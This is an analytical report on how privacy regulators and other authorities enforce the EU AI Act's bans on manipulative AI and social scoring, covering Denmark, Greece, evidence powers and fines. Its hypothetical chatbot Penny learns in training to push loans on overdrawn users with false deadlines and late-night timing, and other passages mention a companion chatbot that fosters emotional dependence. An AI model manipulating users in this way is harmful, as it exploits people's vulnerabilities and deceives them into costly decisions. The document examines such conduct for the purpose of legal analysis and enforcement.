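# Privacy regulators as enforcers of the EU bans on manipulative AI and social scoring

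## What the bans forbid and what enforcing them requires

The European Union adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), its general law on artificial intelligence, in June 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August of that year. It sorts AI systems by risk, and most carry no new duties. Companies behind chatbots and deepfake tools must disclose what is artificial. Systems for sensitive uses such as credit, welfare benefits or policing count as high-risk, and their makers must meet detailed requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. At the highest level of risk, Article 5 bans certain practices outright.

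Three of the bans in Article 5 concern influencing people's decisions or judging their conduct. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(b) the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and Article 5(1)(c) social scoring. Most of the others deal with crime prediction, facial recognition and biometrics. Bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

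Each EU member state designates one or more market surveillance authorities to enforce these bans and the AI Act's other rules on AI systems. Several states have given at least part of this job to their privacy regulator, which already enforces data protection law. Whether a privacy regulator suits the job depends on what an enforcer has to prove and what it can demand from a company to prove it.

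The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest account of what an enforcer has to prove, with some 135 pages of conditions and examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the AI Act means. Until it does, national authorities have little other guidance.

All three bans apply only when someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. Both the provider, who develops and markets the system, and the deployer, who uses it professionally, are responsible. A public authority that builds a scoring tool for its own staff counts as putting it into service. The Act does not cover military systems or research done before a system reaches the market. Its exemption for free and open-source software does not extend to banned practices.

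### Harmful manipulation

The manipulation ban has four conditions, and all of them must hold at once:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of material distortion. That is, they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
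4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission adds that there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion, and from the distortion to the harm. The second part of *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, treats this link as a fifth condition. Counting it separately seems better, since an enforcer will need separate evidence for it.

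The Act does not define the three kinds of technique, so the European Commission has defined them. Subliminal techniques use stimuli that people cannot consciously notice, such as an image that flashes by too fast or a voice masked by other sounds. Purposefully manipulative techniques steer behaviour in a way that undermines free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or a person's situation. The Commission's examples include background audio that makes users anxious and persuasive messages that an AI system tailors to someone's personal data. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, for example when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice. The ban also protects people who notice the attempt but still cannot resist it. Ordinary chatbot errors normally fall outside the ban, provided the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system away from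 sensitive fields such as health or elections.

The Commission distinguishes lawful persuasion from manipulation mainly by openness. A company is using lawful persuasion if it analyses its customers' emotions with their knowledge in order to serve them better, but it is manipulating them if it secretly infers their mood and offers goods at a higher price when they are most likely to buy. The software might be nearly the same in both cases, but the purpose and what the company has told people differ.

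The concept of material distortion and its standard of proof both come from EU consumer law. An enforcer must show that the technique is capable of changing people's behaviour, given the scientific knowledge and the available information about how the system affects people in real life. It need not show that anyone's behaviour changed. The enforcer normally considers the effect on the average member of the group that the system targets. This works badly for a system that tailors its messages to each person, because each user sees something different. In such cases, the Commission allows the enforcer to examine the effect on specific individuals.

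Significant harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. In judging it, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how it accumulates and combines with other harms, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. Injury or incitement to self-harm is significant, but bruises and passing discomfort are not. The difficult cases are psychological, and the Commission concedes that such harm is harder to measure and may not be apparent at first. Its guidelines include among their examples of harm a companion chatbot, an AI product that acts as a friend or partner, that makes users emotionally dependent, to the point of addiction-like behaviour and possible suicidal behaviour. They list a companion chatbot whose human-like features merely make it more engaging as unlikely to cause significant harm. An enforcer would have to decide where a real product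 lies between these two examples, presumably with help from psychologists.

### One chatbot, condition by condition

Suppose a company offers a free budgeting app in the EU with a chatbot named Penny. The company earns a commission whenever a user borrows from a partner lender, and it has trained Penny to maximise those commissions. Nobody wrote a sales script, but in training Penny learned to rely on two effective tactics. It falsely claims that a loan offer expires at midnight, and it brings up the loan late in the evening on days when the user's account is overdrawn. A user who is overdrawn by EUR 300 borrows EUR 6,000 at 39% a year.

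The market condition is quick to check because the app is available to anyone in the EU, and it does not matter that the app is free.

The technique is not much harder to establish. The invented deadline is deceptive, and the timing is manipulative because it uses financial data to catch people at a weak moment. The guidelines expressly cover systems that learn manipulation from their training data or from rewards in training, so both tactics can count even if the company designed neither.

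Proving distortion takes investigation, because one user's regret is weak evidence. The best evidence would be the company's own figures. If 2% of users accepted the loan when Penny offered it honestly, and 9% accepted it when Penny used the false deadline at night, the gap would strongly suggest that the tactics, rather than the merits of the loan, produced the decision. That inference holds only if the company assigned users to the two versions at random, because people who are overdrawn at eleven at night may want loans more than other people do. An investigator has to know enough about experiments to ask how users were assigned.

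The interest on the loan helps to show harm. If the user repays nothing, it comes to EUR 2,340 in the first year, a heavy sum for someone who could not cover EUR 300. Thousands of similar loans would strengthen the case, since scale counts. If Penny had used the same tricks to sell a EUR 4 colour theme for the app, the proof of technique and distortion would be just as strong, but the ban would almost certainly not apply because the harm would be too small.

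The remaining element is the causal link, which the company could dispute by arguing that this user had lost a job the week before and would have borrowed anyway. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that a company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. But a company that watched its acceptance rates rise every night would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

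Nearly all the evidence in this example, including the training objective, message logs and acceptance rates, is on the company's servers. A user sees a friendly message and a loan offer, and may never learn that other people saw something different.

### Exploiting vulnerabilities

Penny might also break the vulnerability ban, which covers AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban again requires that the system have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and that significant harm follow or be reasonably likely. The European Commission counts temporary conditions such as unemployment and over-indebtedness as economic situations. Its example of an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products resembles Penny.

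The list of vulnerabilities is closed. Loneliness is not on it, because anyone can be lonely, and the Commission says such cases should be assessed under the manipulation ban instead. This matters for companion chatbots, whose adult users may be lonely without being old, disabled or poor. Sorting customers by their brand of phone or the size of their city does not count as exploiting poverty. Unintended bias in training data does not automatically count as exploitation either, but a company may be exploiting a vulnerable group if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against that group and that serious harm is likely, and does nothing.

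Proof is easier in one respect than for manipulation, because the enforcer does not have to show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The law presumes that children and the other protected groups are less able to defend themselves. The Commission also recommends precaution in cases of doubt, and regards some risks as acceptable for adults but unacceptable for children. One of its examples is an AI toy that praises a child for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

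When a practice could fall under both the manipulation ban and the vulnerability ban, its dominant feature determines which one applies. The manipulation ban covers a trick that works on everybody, and the vulnerability ban covers one aimed at a protected group.

### Social scoring

The scoring ban is built differently. It asks nothing about techniques, distorted decisions or significant harm. An AI system must evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time, using their social behaviour or their personal characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted. The resulting score must then lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment of at least one of two kinds:

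- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one where the data arose, or
- treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour or its gravity.

The score can be a number, a rank or a label. The phrase "over a certain period" excludes a single rating from one specific situation, although the European Commission warns against reading it so strictly that companies can sidestep the ban. Singling a person out for an extra fraud inspection counts as unfavourable treatment, even if it causes no harm. The ban can still apply when an official weighs the score alongside other facts, as long as the AI output plays a sufficiently important role in the decision. The ban covers both private companies and public bodies.

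A welfare agency would be using data from unrelated contexts if, for example, it estimated the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or behaviour on social platforms. The Commission's example of disproportionate treatment is a municipality that withdraws benefits from residents whose low "trustworthiness" scores reflect late library books and rubbish put out on the wrong day. Many familiar scores remain lawful. A lender may score applicants on income and debts, and an insurer may raise a driver's premium in proportion to the risk if the car's records show speeding.

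The social scoring ban is the closest to a privacy regulator's daily work. The scores will usually involve profiling, which in data protection law means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. Privacy regulators have long asked whether an organisation collected data for one purpose and used it for another, and whether it needed the data at all. The Commission observes that using data from unrelated contexts will in most cases also violate data protection law. Checking a scoring system should also take the authority less effort, because the Commission expects the provider and deployer to show that the practice is legitimate, including by disclosing how the system works and where its data came from. The Commission's guidelines contain no equally explicit statement about the manipulation ban.

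### No intent required, but a narrow reading

An enforcer does not have to prove that a company meant to manipulate anyone. The Act refers to the "objective" or the "effect" of distorting behaviour, and the European Commission concludes that intent is sufficient but not necessary. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the reference to effect was added to the Commission's original proposal during the negotiations.

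The Commission nevertheless wants authorities to interpret all the bans narrowly, since they interfere most with the freedom of others and carry the highest fines. This is compatible with not requiring intent, because a narrow reading limits the conduct a ban covers and doesn't depend on the company's state of mind. The Commission would not treat a technique as purposefully manipulative if the system's manipulative behaviour is merely incidental and the provider took appropriate steps to prevent serious harm. A regulator will therefore have to ask what the company tested, what it learned and what it did next, even if it may not need to ask what the company wanted.

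The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold for the bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities as high and partly subjective. This gives a cautious authority good reason to prefer another law when one is available, as it usually is for a privacy regulator.

### What a privacy regulator does under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the processing of personal data in the EU. Independent authorities in every member state enforce it. People who believe an organisation has misused their data can complain to the regulator, which must investigate to an appropriate extent and report back. Regulators also open cases on their own initiative, often after press reports.

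Article 58 of the GDPR sets out the powers of privacy regulators. They can carry out audits, order a company to supply information, and obtain access to all the personal data and other information they need for their tasks. They can also enter premises and examine data-processing equipment, subject to procedural law. If they find an infringement, they can issue a reprimand, order changes to the processing, restrict or ban it, order the erasure of data, and impose a fine. Where a company operates across borders, the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment generally leads the case. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, settles disputes among them.

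For manipulation, the most useful GDPR rule is the fairness principle. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, organisations must not process personal data in ways that are unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the person. The Board regards dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, as violations of this principle. In Penny's case, a regulator could challenge the use of overdraft data to time a sales pitch without proving that anyone suffered significant harm, and could also challenge the EUR 4 colour theme.

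The GDPR applies only to personal data, so a video system that flashed the same hidden image at every viewer might fall outside it. Its duties fall mainly on whoever decides why and how to process the data, whereas the AI Act can also stop a developer from placing the system on the market. Neither law displaces the other, and the same practice can lead to proceedings under both.

### What a market surveillance authority can demand

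Market surveillance comes from product safety. Its general rulebook, Regulation 2019/1020, gives authorities power over goods such as toys and machinery, and Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends that regulation to all AI systems within the Act's scope. Authorities may act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, including researchers and campaign groups the system did not affect. Each year authorities must report to the Commission on the banned practices that occurred and the measures they took.

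The Act adds two strong investigative rights, but neither was written with the bans in mind. Both apply only to high-risk AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 12 gives authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data. Paragraph 13 gives them access to source code, but only if they need it to check compliance with the special requirements for high-risk systems and have already exhausted tests and audits or found them insufficient.

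The restriction makes some bans harder to enforce than others. Scoring systems for credit or public benefits will often be high-risk, so an authority can at least obtain their training data. Shopping assistants and companion chatbots often will not be, and in those cases an authority that suspects manipulation has no express right to the training data.

Authorities still have the general powers in Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020. They can require documents, technical specifications and data on a product's compliance, including access to embedded software where they need it to assess compliance. They can enter business premises and carry out unannounced inspections. They can also obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets them use the inspection and sampling powers remotely. For a chatbot, this could mean opening accounts as ordinary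 customers, holding hundreds of conversations and recording how the replies change with the supposed user's age, mood or bank balance. Such tests would reveal the techniques the chatbot uses, but they would be much weaker evidence of distorted behaviour or harm among real users.

The scope of the general power to require data is open to argument. A company could argue that the special right to training data would be pointless if authorities could already demand that data from everyone. An authority could reply that Article 74(12) leaves its powers under Regulation 2019/1020 intact, and that it cannot judge compliance with a ban on manipulative effects without figures on those effects. The authority seems to have the stronger argument for test results and user statistics, but its case for complete training sets is less certain.

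The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and certain AI systems. Under the amended text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Office may order companies within its remit to provide access to their AI systems and to explain them. The sentence granting this power does not limit it to high-risk systems. Article 74 contains no equivalent power for national authorities.

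A privacy regulator that is also a market surveillance authority has powers under both the GDPR and the AI Act. Its GDPR right to "all information" it needs is not limited to high-risk AI systems either, but that right covers only information needed for GDPR tasks. Whether the regulator may reuse that information to prove an AI Act violation is likely to depend partly on national procedure, and well-advised companies will raise the issue.

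### From suspicion to a ban across the EU

Article 79 lays down a procedure for AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An explanatory recital in the Act, which Springlex (2024) reprints, extends it to systems that violate the bans. The procedure runs roughly as follows, going by the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 79* and the 2024 text of the law:

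1. An authority with sufficient reason to see a risk evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, with particular attention to vulnerable groups.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the operator to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The operator has at most 15 working days.
3. If the problem extends beyond national borders, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.
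4. If the operator fails to act adequately, the authority provisionally restricts or prohibits the system on its own market and notifies the others.

The other authorities can then object within three months, or within 30 days if the case is about a banned practice. If nobody objects and the Commission has no doubts of its own, the measure stands and the other countries follow it. If there is a dispute, the Commission consults the authority and the operator and decides whether the national measure was justified. It has six months from the notification to decide, or 60 days for banned practices.

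Privacy regulators are used to the GDPR, which sends their disputes with foreign counterparts to a board of fellow regulators. The AI Act sends such disputes to the Commission, which also wrote the guidelines on the bans. A small national authority could thus start a case that removes a chatbot from the entire EU market, but it would have to defend its evidence of distortion and harm within weeks.

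### Fines and dates

The AI Act allows fines of up to EUR 35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violations of Article 5. The top tier of GDPR fines, which includes breaches of the fairness principle, has a maximum of EUR 20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 1 billion, the maximum fine would be EUR 70 million under the AI Act and EUR 40 million under the GDPR.

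For small companies, the GDPR allows the larger fine. The AI Act caps their fines at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, and the GDPR has no such rule. A start-up with a turnover of EUR 40 million would risk at most EUR 2.8 million under the AI Act and EUR 20 million under the GDPR. A very small company can make a chatbot with very many users, so the GDPR may sometimes be the greater threat. Under both laws, each member state decides whether public bodies can be fined, which matters for social scoring by tax offices and municipalities.

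The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, including to systems that were on the market before that day. For the first six months no authority could impose the Act's fines, although the European Commission considered that people could already rely on the bans in national courts. The rules on penalties took effect on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to designate their authorities.

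It is less clear when the investigative powers began to apply. The Commission wrote in its guidelines that the chapters on governance, enforcement and penalties would apply from August 2025. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, from an unofficial edition of the law, gives 2 August 2026 as the date for that article. This fits the Act's own timetable, which lists the chapters on governance and penalties for 2025 but not the one on market surveillance. If that reading is right, for a year authorities could fine companies for banned practices but could not use the Act's own procedure for taking the systems off the market. They seem to have had little need for it. In early 2026, the opening part of *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reported that no authority had yet announced any action under Article 5.

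## Denmark and Greece: two choices of enforcer

Denmark had its enforcers in place on 2 August 2025, the AI Act's deadline. Greece legislated in 2026, at least five months late. Denmark chose a government agency to enforce the three bans and its privacy regulator to enforce two others, on crime prediction and biometric categorisation. Greece chose its privacy regulator to enforce all the bans, along with much of the rest of the Act.

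### The Danish law

The Danish parliament's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025) divides the bans among three market surveillance authorities. The Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) enforces the bans on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities and social scoring. It also enforces those on building facial recognition databases from scraped images and on inferring emotions at work or in schools. The privacy regulator, Datatilsynet, enforces the bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation. The Court Administration supervises the courts' use of AI outside their judicial work.

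Datatilsynet enforces its two bans only where Denmark's opt-out from parts of EU justice and policing law does not apply. *Høringsnotat om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser*, a note on the public consultation (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024), reports that the Ministry of Justice decides which systems the opt-out covers. Crime prediction is mostly police work, so the Ministry of Justice may end up deciding how much of that ban Datatilsynet can enforce.

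A Danish authority can demand all the information it needs from providers, deployers, importers and other businesses, including to determine whether a case is within its competence. Its inspectors can enter business premises without a court order, test an AI system on the spot and bring independent experts. These powers don't depend on the system being high-risk, unlike the AI Act's express right to training data. An inspector who suspects that a shopping assistant is manipulative can therefore rely on a national statute, though a company might still argue that EU law sets the limits of access.

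Two business groups objected to these powers. The trade association IT-Branchen criticised the words "all information", and the employers' organisation Dansk Industri considered inspections without a court order constitutionally doubtful. The ministry kept both the wording and the inspections. It pointed out that the bill already contained the word "necessary", and that inspectors would normally have to ask for information before visiting a business.

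Having its own statute may also have let Denmark enforce the bans without waiting for the EU's enforcement rules. The European Commission has stated in a report on the lists of banned and high-risk uses that those rules apply only from 2 August 2026. The Danish powers took effect a year earlier.

If the agency finds a violation, it can order the company to comply. It can also suspend the supply of a system that may pose a risk while it investigates. It cannot impose fines. Breaking a ban is a criminal offence in Denmark, and the courts set the fine. The courts also set fines in Danish GDPR cases, so choosing Datatilsynet would not have changed this. The minister may later introduce fixed-penalty notices for simple cases, but only once the courts have developed a clear practice.

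### The ministry's reasons

The consultation draft named both authorities but did not say what each would enforce. Lawyers, employers, the regional governments, the Danish Institute for Human Rights and Datatilsynet itself all asked about this, and the ministry then wrote the division into the bill.

Its note justifies having several authorities on the grounds that the AI Act envisages supervision by sector, so the work should not go to privacy regulators alone. In June 2024 the government had likewise told a parliamentary committee, in an answer published by Folketinget (2024), that several authorities were always meant to supervise the Act. The note does not explain why biometric categorisation should suit a privacy regulator and social scoring should not. Social scoring is hardly less data-heavy, so the ministry does not seem to have divided the bans by how much data they involve.

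The Data Ethics Council, which advises the government, wanted Datatilsynet to have the whole job. It cited Datatilsynet's experience, its greater independence and the overlap with data protection law. Danske Advokater, the trade association of Danish law firms, asked for the agency to become as independent as Datatilsynet. The Institute for Human Rights pointed out that the agency would remain subordinate to its ministry.

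The ministry answered that the agency's independence is "functional", meaning that the government may not instruct it in individual cases or influence its priorities and guidance. The GDPR also requires a regulator to choose its own staff, who answer only to the regulator. The ministry argued that the AI Act contains no such requirement and resembles the EU's rules on product surveillance and digital services. That seems right as a reading of the law, but it shows only that Denmark was allowed to choose the agency, not that the agency was the better choice.

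The law does contain one real safeguard for the agency's independence. Nobody can appeal its decisions to another administrative body, so the minister cannot overturn them. The Data Ethics Council saw a drawback, because companies would have to go to courts that are slow and lack technical expertise, but the ministry thought independence mattered more.

Datatilsynet objected that the draft would make it negotiate certain rules with the agency, although the two were supposed to be equals. The ministry removed that requirement. Although Datatilsynet would enforce only two minor bans, it also warned that it would be taking on tasks it had never performed, and asked for their cost to be counted.

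Denmark's early start covered only the bans. In August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that a bill on supervising more of the Act had lapsed with the March election. Denmark had nobody to enforce the Act's transparency rules, which had just taken effect.

### Six conditions instead of four

In October 2025 the agency issued guidance on its new task. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker* (2025) divides the manipulation ban into six conditions, compared with the European Commission's four, because it splits material distortion into three. The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour or have that result (the third condition), they must do so by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision (the fourth), and people must take a decision they would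 not otherwise have taken (the fifth).

In its one-page summary for the public, *Forbudt brug af AI*, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen counts the conditions differently and lists three: a harmful technique, changed behaviour and significant harm. The number matters little compared with what the agency wants proved for each condition, and in places it seems to want more than the Commission does.

It asks for less on technique. An investigator need not decide which of the three kinds of technique a system uses, since they overlap.

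The Danish test for distortion is stricter than the Commission's. For the Commission, it is enough that a technique can change people's behaviour. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen says that the technique must either be intended to distort behaviour or have already done so, and that its influence must have been predominant. Under the fifth condition, the agency requires proof, on a balance of probabilities, that the person would not have taken the decision without the AI system. The investigator should compare the decision with the person's usual choices, preferences and attitudes.

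For example, the budgeting chatbot Penny uses a false deadline and late-night messages to sell loans. Suppose 2% of users accept an honest offer and 9% accept the manipulative one. If the company assigned users to the offers at random and the tricks put nobody off, about two in every nine people who accepted the manipulative offer would have borrowed anyway. The chance that any one of them borrowed because of the tricks is therefore seven in nine, or 78%, which is more likely than not.

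Now suppose 6% accept the honest offer. Three of every nine borrowers then borrowed because of the tricks, so any given borrower would probably have borrowed anyway. The tricks still produce 3,000 additional loans among 100,000 users. The Commission's test could cover this case because the tricks plainly can change behaviour, but the Danish test, read literally, might not. If acceptance rates were the only evidence, the agency could prove an effect on any individual only if the tricks more than doubled the rate.

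The agency may not always demand separate proof, since it also calls the fifth condition an automatic consequence of the earlier ones. Its guidance also doesn't bind the courts. But a company's lawyers would quote the sentence about individual proof.

Under the guidance, the more people are harmed, the less each must suffer for the harm to be significant. Financial harm is significant if one person pays out a large share of their wealth and cannot recover it, if several people lose moderate sums, or if a large number lose amounts that are merely inconvenient in everyday life. Examples of significant psychological harm range from one person needing long psychiatric treatment to many needing to see a psychologist. This makes it easier to apply the ban to mass-market manipulation than a focus on individual victims would. Harm to companies does not count. Harm that has not yet happened counts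 in principle, but Digitaliseringsstyrelsen expects the threshold for applying the ban without actual harm to be high in practice.

The agency's example is an easy case because it describes fraud, which the police could pursue without the AI Act. A chatbot pretends to be a teenager and texts more than 100 people who are the right age to have teenage children. It claims to have received a small penalty charge, attaches a fake bill and sends repeated emotional messages insisting that payment was due yesterday. The guidance would be more useful if it took a lawful business, such as a shop or a lender, and explained when its sales chatbot would break the ban on manipulation.

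### The first Danish inspections

In September 2026 the agency announced that it had completed its first inspections under the bans, about thirteen months after the law took effect. Telemarketing was among the sectors it inspected, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). Danish law allows but does not require the agency to publish its decisions, and none from these inspections appears to be public, so it is not known which ban the inspectors applied, what evidence they gathered or whether they found a violation.

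The agency may have inspected telemarketers under the ban on manipulation, since they make a living by persuading people, or under the ban on inferring emotions at work, which is at least as plausible. It enforces both bans, and software that monitors the voices of call-centre staff is an obvious target for the second. During the consultation, the trade union confederation FH had specifically asked for early checks on emotion recognition in workplaces. The inspections show that an authority has begun to use the bans, but until the agency publishes more, they don't show whether it can prove manipulation.

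### The Greek law

Greece adopted Law 5321/2026 to put the AI Act into effect. Its privacy regulator, the Hellenic DPA, lists the roles it received:

- market surveillance authority for the prohibited practices, for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act (among them credit, welfare benefits and policing) and for the transparency rules
- Greece's single point of contact for the Commission and for other countries' authorities
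- recipient of complaints about infringements of the Act
- notified body, meaning an outside assessor, for certain high-risk systems before they reach the market
- joint operator, with the telecommunications regulator EETT, of a sandbox in which companies can test AI systems under supervision.

A person in Greece who suspects that a chatbot is manipulative can complain to a single authority, which can open a case under the AI Act, the GDPR or both. In Denmark, the same complaint might fall to the agency, Datatilsynet or both. The Danish ministry declined to put coordination rules in the law and left the matter to cooperation and guidance.

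Greece has no published case under the bans so far, and there are small signs that enforcement started late. In its statement, the regulator wrote that the bans apply from 2 February 2026, a year after they took effect.

### The other member states

Most countries were running late when *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* surveyed all 27 member states on 23 July 2025, shortly before the deadline. Thirteen had not announced any authority, and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. The 14 governments with some plan mostly relied on several existing authorities for market surveillance. Privacy regulators were often among them, although some countries left them out.

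The European Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries by March 2026, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The list, which appears in the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, includes only one privacy regulator, Luxembourg's. Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovenia chose communications regulators, and Latvia chose its consumer authority.

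| Country | Plan in July 2025, per *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* | Contact point listed by the European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | yes | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment |
| Italy | yes | National Cybersecurity Agency |
| Spain | yes | AI supervision agency (decision pending) |
| Luxembourg | yes | privacy regulator (decision pending) |
| Denmark | yes | none |
| Finland | yes | none |
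| Germany | unofficial draft only | none |
| France | none public | none |
| Netherlands | none public | none |
| Greece | none public | none |

A country with a blank in the last column may still have an enforcer. Denmark's entry was still blank even though its law had named the Agency for Digital Government as contact point in 2025. An entry also doesn't show who enforces the bans, because a contact point may only coordinate the work of others. In France the process took a long time because it was difficult to divide powers among authorities. These choices also reflect rivalry between institutions.

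### For and against privacy regulators

In July 2024, the European Data Protection Board, in which the national privacy regulators sit, recommended its members mainly as market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems (Statement 3/2024). Its reasons, which also apply to the bans, were that privacy regulators are independent of government, already deal with AI because so much of it runs on personal data, and are used to weighing fundamental rights. The Board was speaking in its members' interest, but EU law does guarantee their independence.

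Privacy regulators also have relevant experience, though it is narrower than the Board implies. They know how to find out what data a company holds about someone and what it infers from that data. This covers most of what a social scoring case requires, but perhaps half of what a manipulation case requires, because the authority must also show how the system affected people's decisions and how badly it harmed them. The GDPR does not require regulators to prove either.

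One objection to using privacy regulators is that the AI Act borrows its methods from product safety. Product inspectors buy samples, test them and order dangerous goods off the market, whereas privacy regulators examine how organisations handle data. The objection has some force for the withdrawal procedure, which is new to privacy regulators. It has less force for gathering evidence. A laboratory test can show that a toaster is dangerous, but a chatbot's effect on customers appears mainly in the company's logs and experiments, and privacy regulators routinely obtain internal records.

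A better objection is that the concept of material distortion comes from consumer law. Consumer authorities have years of experience judging when a sales practice changes what people buy, and they could apply it to chatbots. Latvia's choice of contact point fits this argument, but Denmark's choice of enforcer doesn't, because the Agency for Digital Government is not a consumer authority. Consumer authorities would, however, be poorly placed to examine a tax office that scores taxpayers, because they deal with traders and their customers.

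Both arguments about expertise are somewhat weaker because an authority can get expertise from outside in a way that it cannot get independence. Danish inspectors may bring independent experts, and the Act sets up a scientific panel of up to 60 specialists who support national authorities on request.

The concentration of roles in one authority is more of a problem in Greece than in Denmark. The Hellenic DPA may assess a system before it reaches the market and police it afterwards, and it might hesitate to condemn a system it had approved. The danger is slight for the three bans, because only certain biometric systems among the uses in Annex III need an outside assessor. The Act itself gives that job to the market surveillance authority when police or immigration authorities are the users. A more ordinary worry is that an authority with so many duties will attend first to those with deadlines,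 such as complaints and assessments, and leave difficult manipulation cases until last.

### Can a ministerial agency police scoring by government?

In Denmark, the choice of enforcer matters most for public bodies. Suppose a municipality uses an AI system to rank residents by trustworthiness and cuts the benefits of those at the bottom. The agency could demand the documents, test the system and order the municipality to stop. The municipality would not expect a fine, though, because, as the ministry explained, public bodies can be fined only for activities comparable to those of a private business, and deciding on benefits is not one.

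The agency would also be investigating its own clients, which would be awkward because it encourages public bodies to adopt AI. According to its website, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen runs the national digital identity and the official mailbox, publishes AI strategies, and offers a catalogue of AI solutions with documented results. The rule against ministerial instructions helps once a case exists, but it does less to ensure that cases are opened. Officials who expect a career in the ministry may avoid cases that would be unwelcome there, even if nobody tells them to.

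Danish and EU lawmakers have both recognised this problem elsewhere. The Danish Court Administration objected to any outside administrative body supervising the courts, and the ministry gave the courts their own arrangement. For high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice, the AI Act requires the supervisor to be either a privacy regulator or a body that meets equivalent conditions. The European Commission notes that the European Data Protection Supervisor, a privacy regulator, supervises the EU's own institutions under the Act and can fine them. There seems to be no good reason for a Danish municipality to have a less independent supervisor than a Commission department has.

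The agency may nonetheless turn out to be strict. Datatilsynet can also still use the GDPR against a municipality that scores its residents, since using data from unrelated contexts will usually break that law too. Datatilsynet will probably end up handling government scoring in Denmark as a data protection case, with the AI Act's ban rarely applied.

### What the Omnibus moved to the AI Office

National designations have mattered less for the best-known chatbots since July 2026. On 8 July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act that also changed the division of work between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office. Under the proposal, as Marcelin described it, the Office would supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as well as those integrated into very large online platforms or search engines, which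 face the strictest duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Lawmakers changed other parts of the package before adopting it, so the final division may contain exceptions that the proposal lacked.

Under the proposal, ChatGPT would fall under the AI Office because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its underlying model. It may also qualify on the other ground, because Computerworld's *ChatGPT bliver snart underlagt nye stramme EU-krav* (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT was due to be designated a very large online platform. An AI assistant inside a major social network would also fall under the Office, whoever made its model.

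The national authority would still supervise Penny if the lender had licensed its model from another company. It would also supervise a companion chatbot from a small firm that builds on someone else's model, and most scoring systems in banks, welfare offices and municipalities. If that firm trained its own general-purpose model, supervision of its chatbot would move to Brussels. A national investigator may therefore have to find out who made the model before knowing whether they have jurisdiction, and switching model suppliers could change which authority supervises a company.

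Marcelin describes the aim as further centralisation, which suggests that national authorities would give these cases up rather than share them. The Danish agency would then have no role in them beyond passing on what it knows. The Hellenic DPA and other privacy regulators could still enforce the GDPR, which the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke leaves unaffected, apart from two special provisions on the use of personal data. A privacy regulator can therefore still investigate how a large chatbot uses what people tell it, even if it can no longer apply the manipulation ban to that chatbot. Ireland's regulator would lead such cases for many of the largest technology companies.

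## Ireland: what a privacy regulator looks at when it supervises AI

Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, leads GDPR supervision of many of the world's largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how it supervised AI products between 2021 and 2025. The bans did not apply for most of that time, so the document shows what a privacy regulator asks about AI without instructions to look for manipulation.

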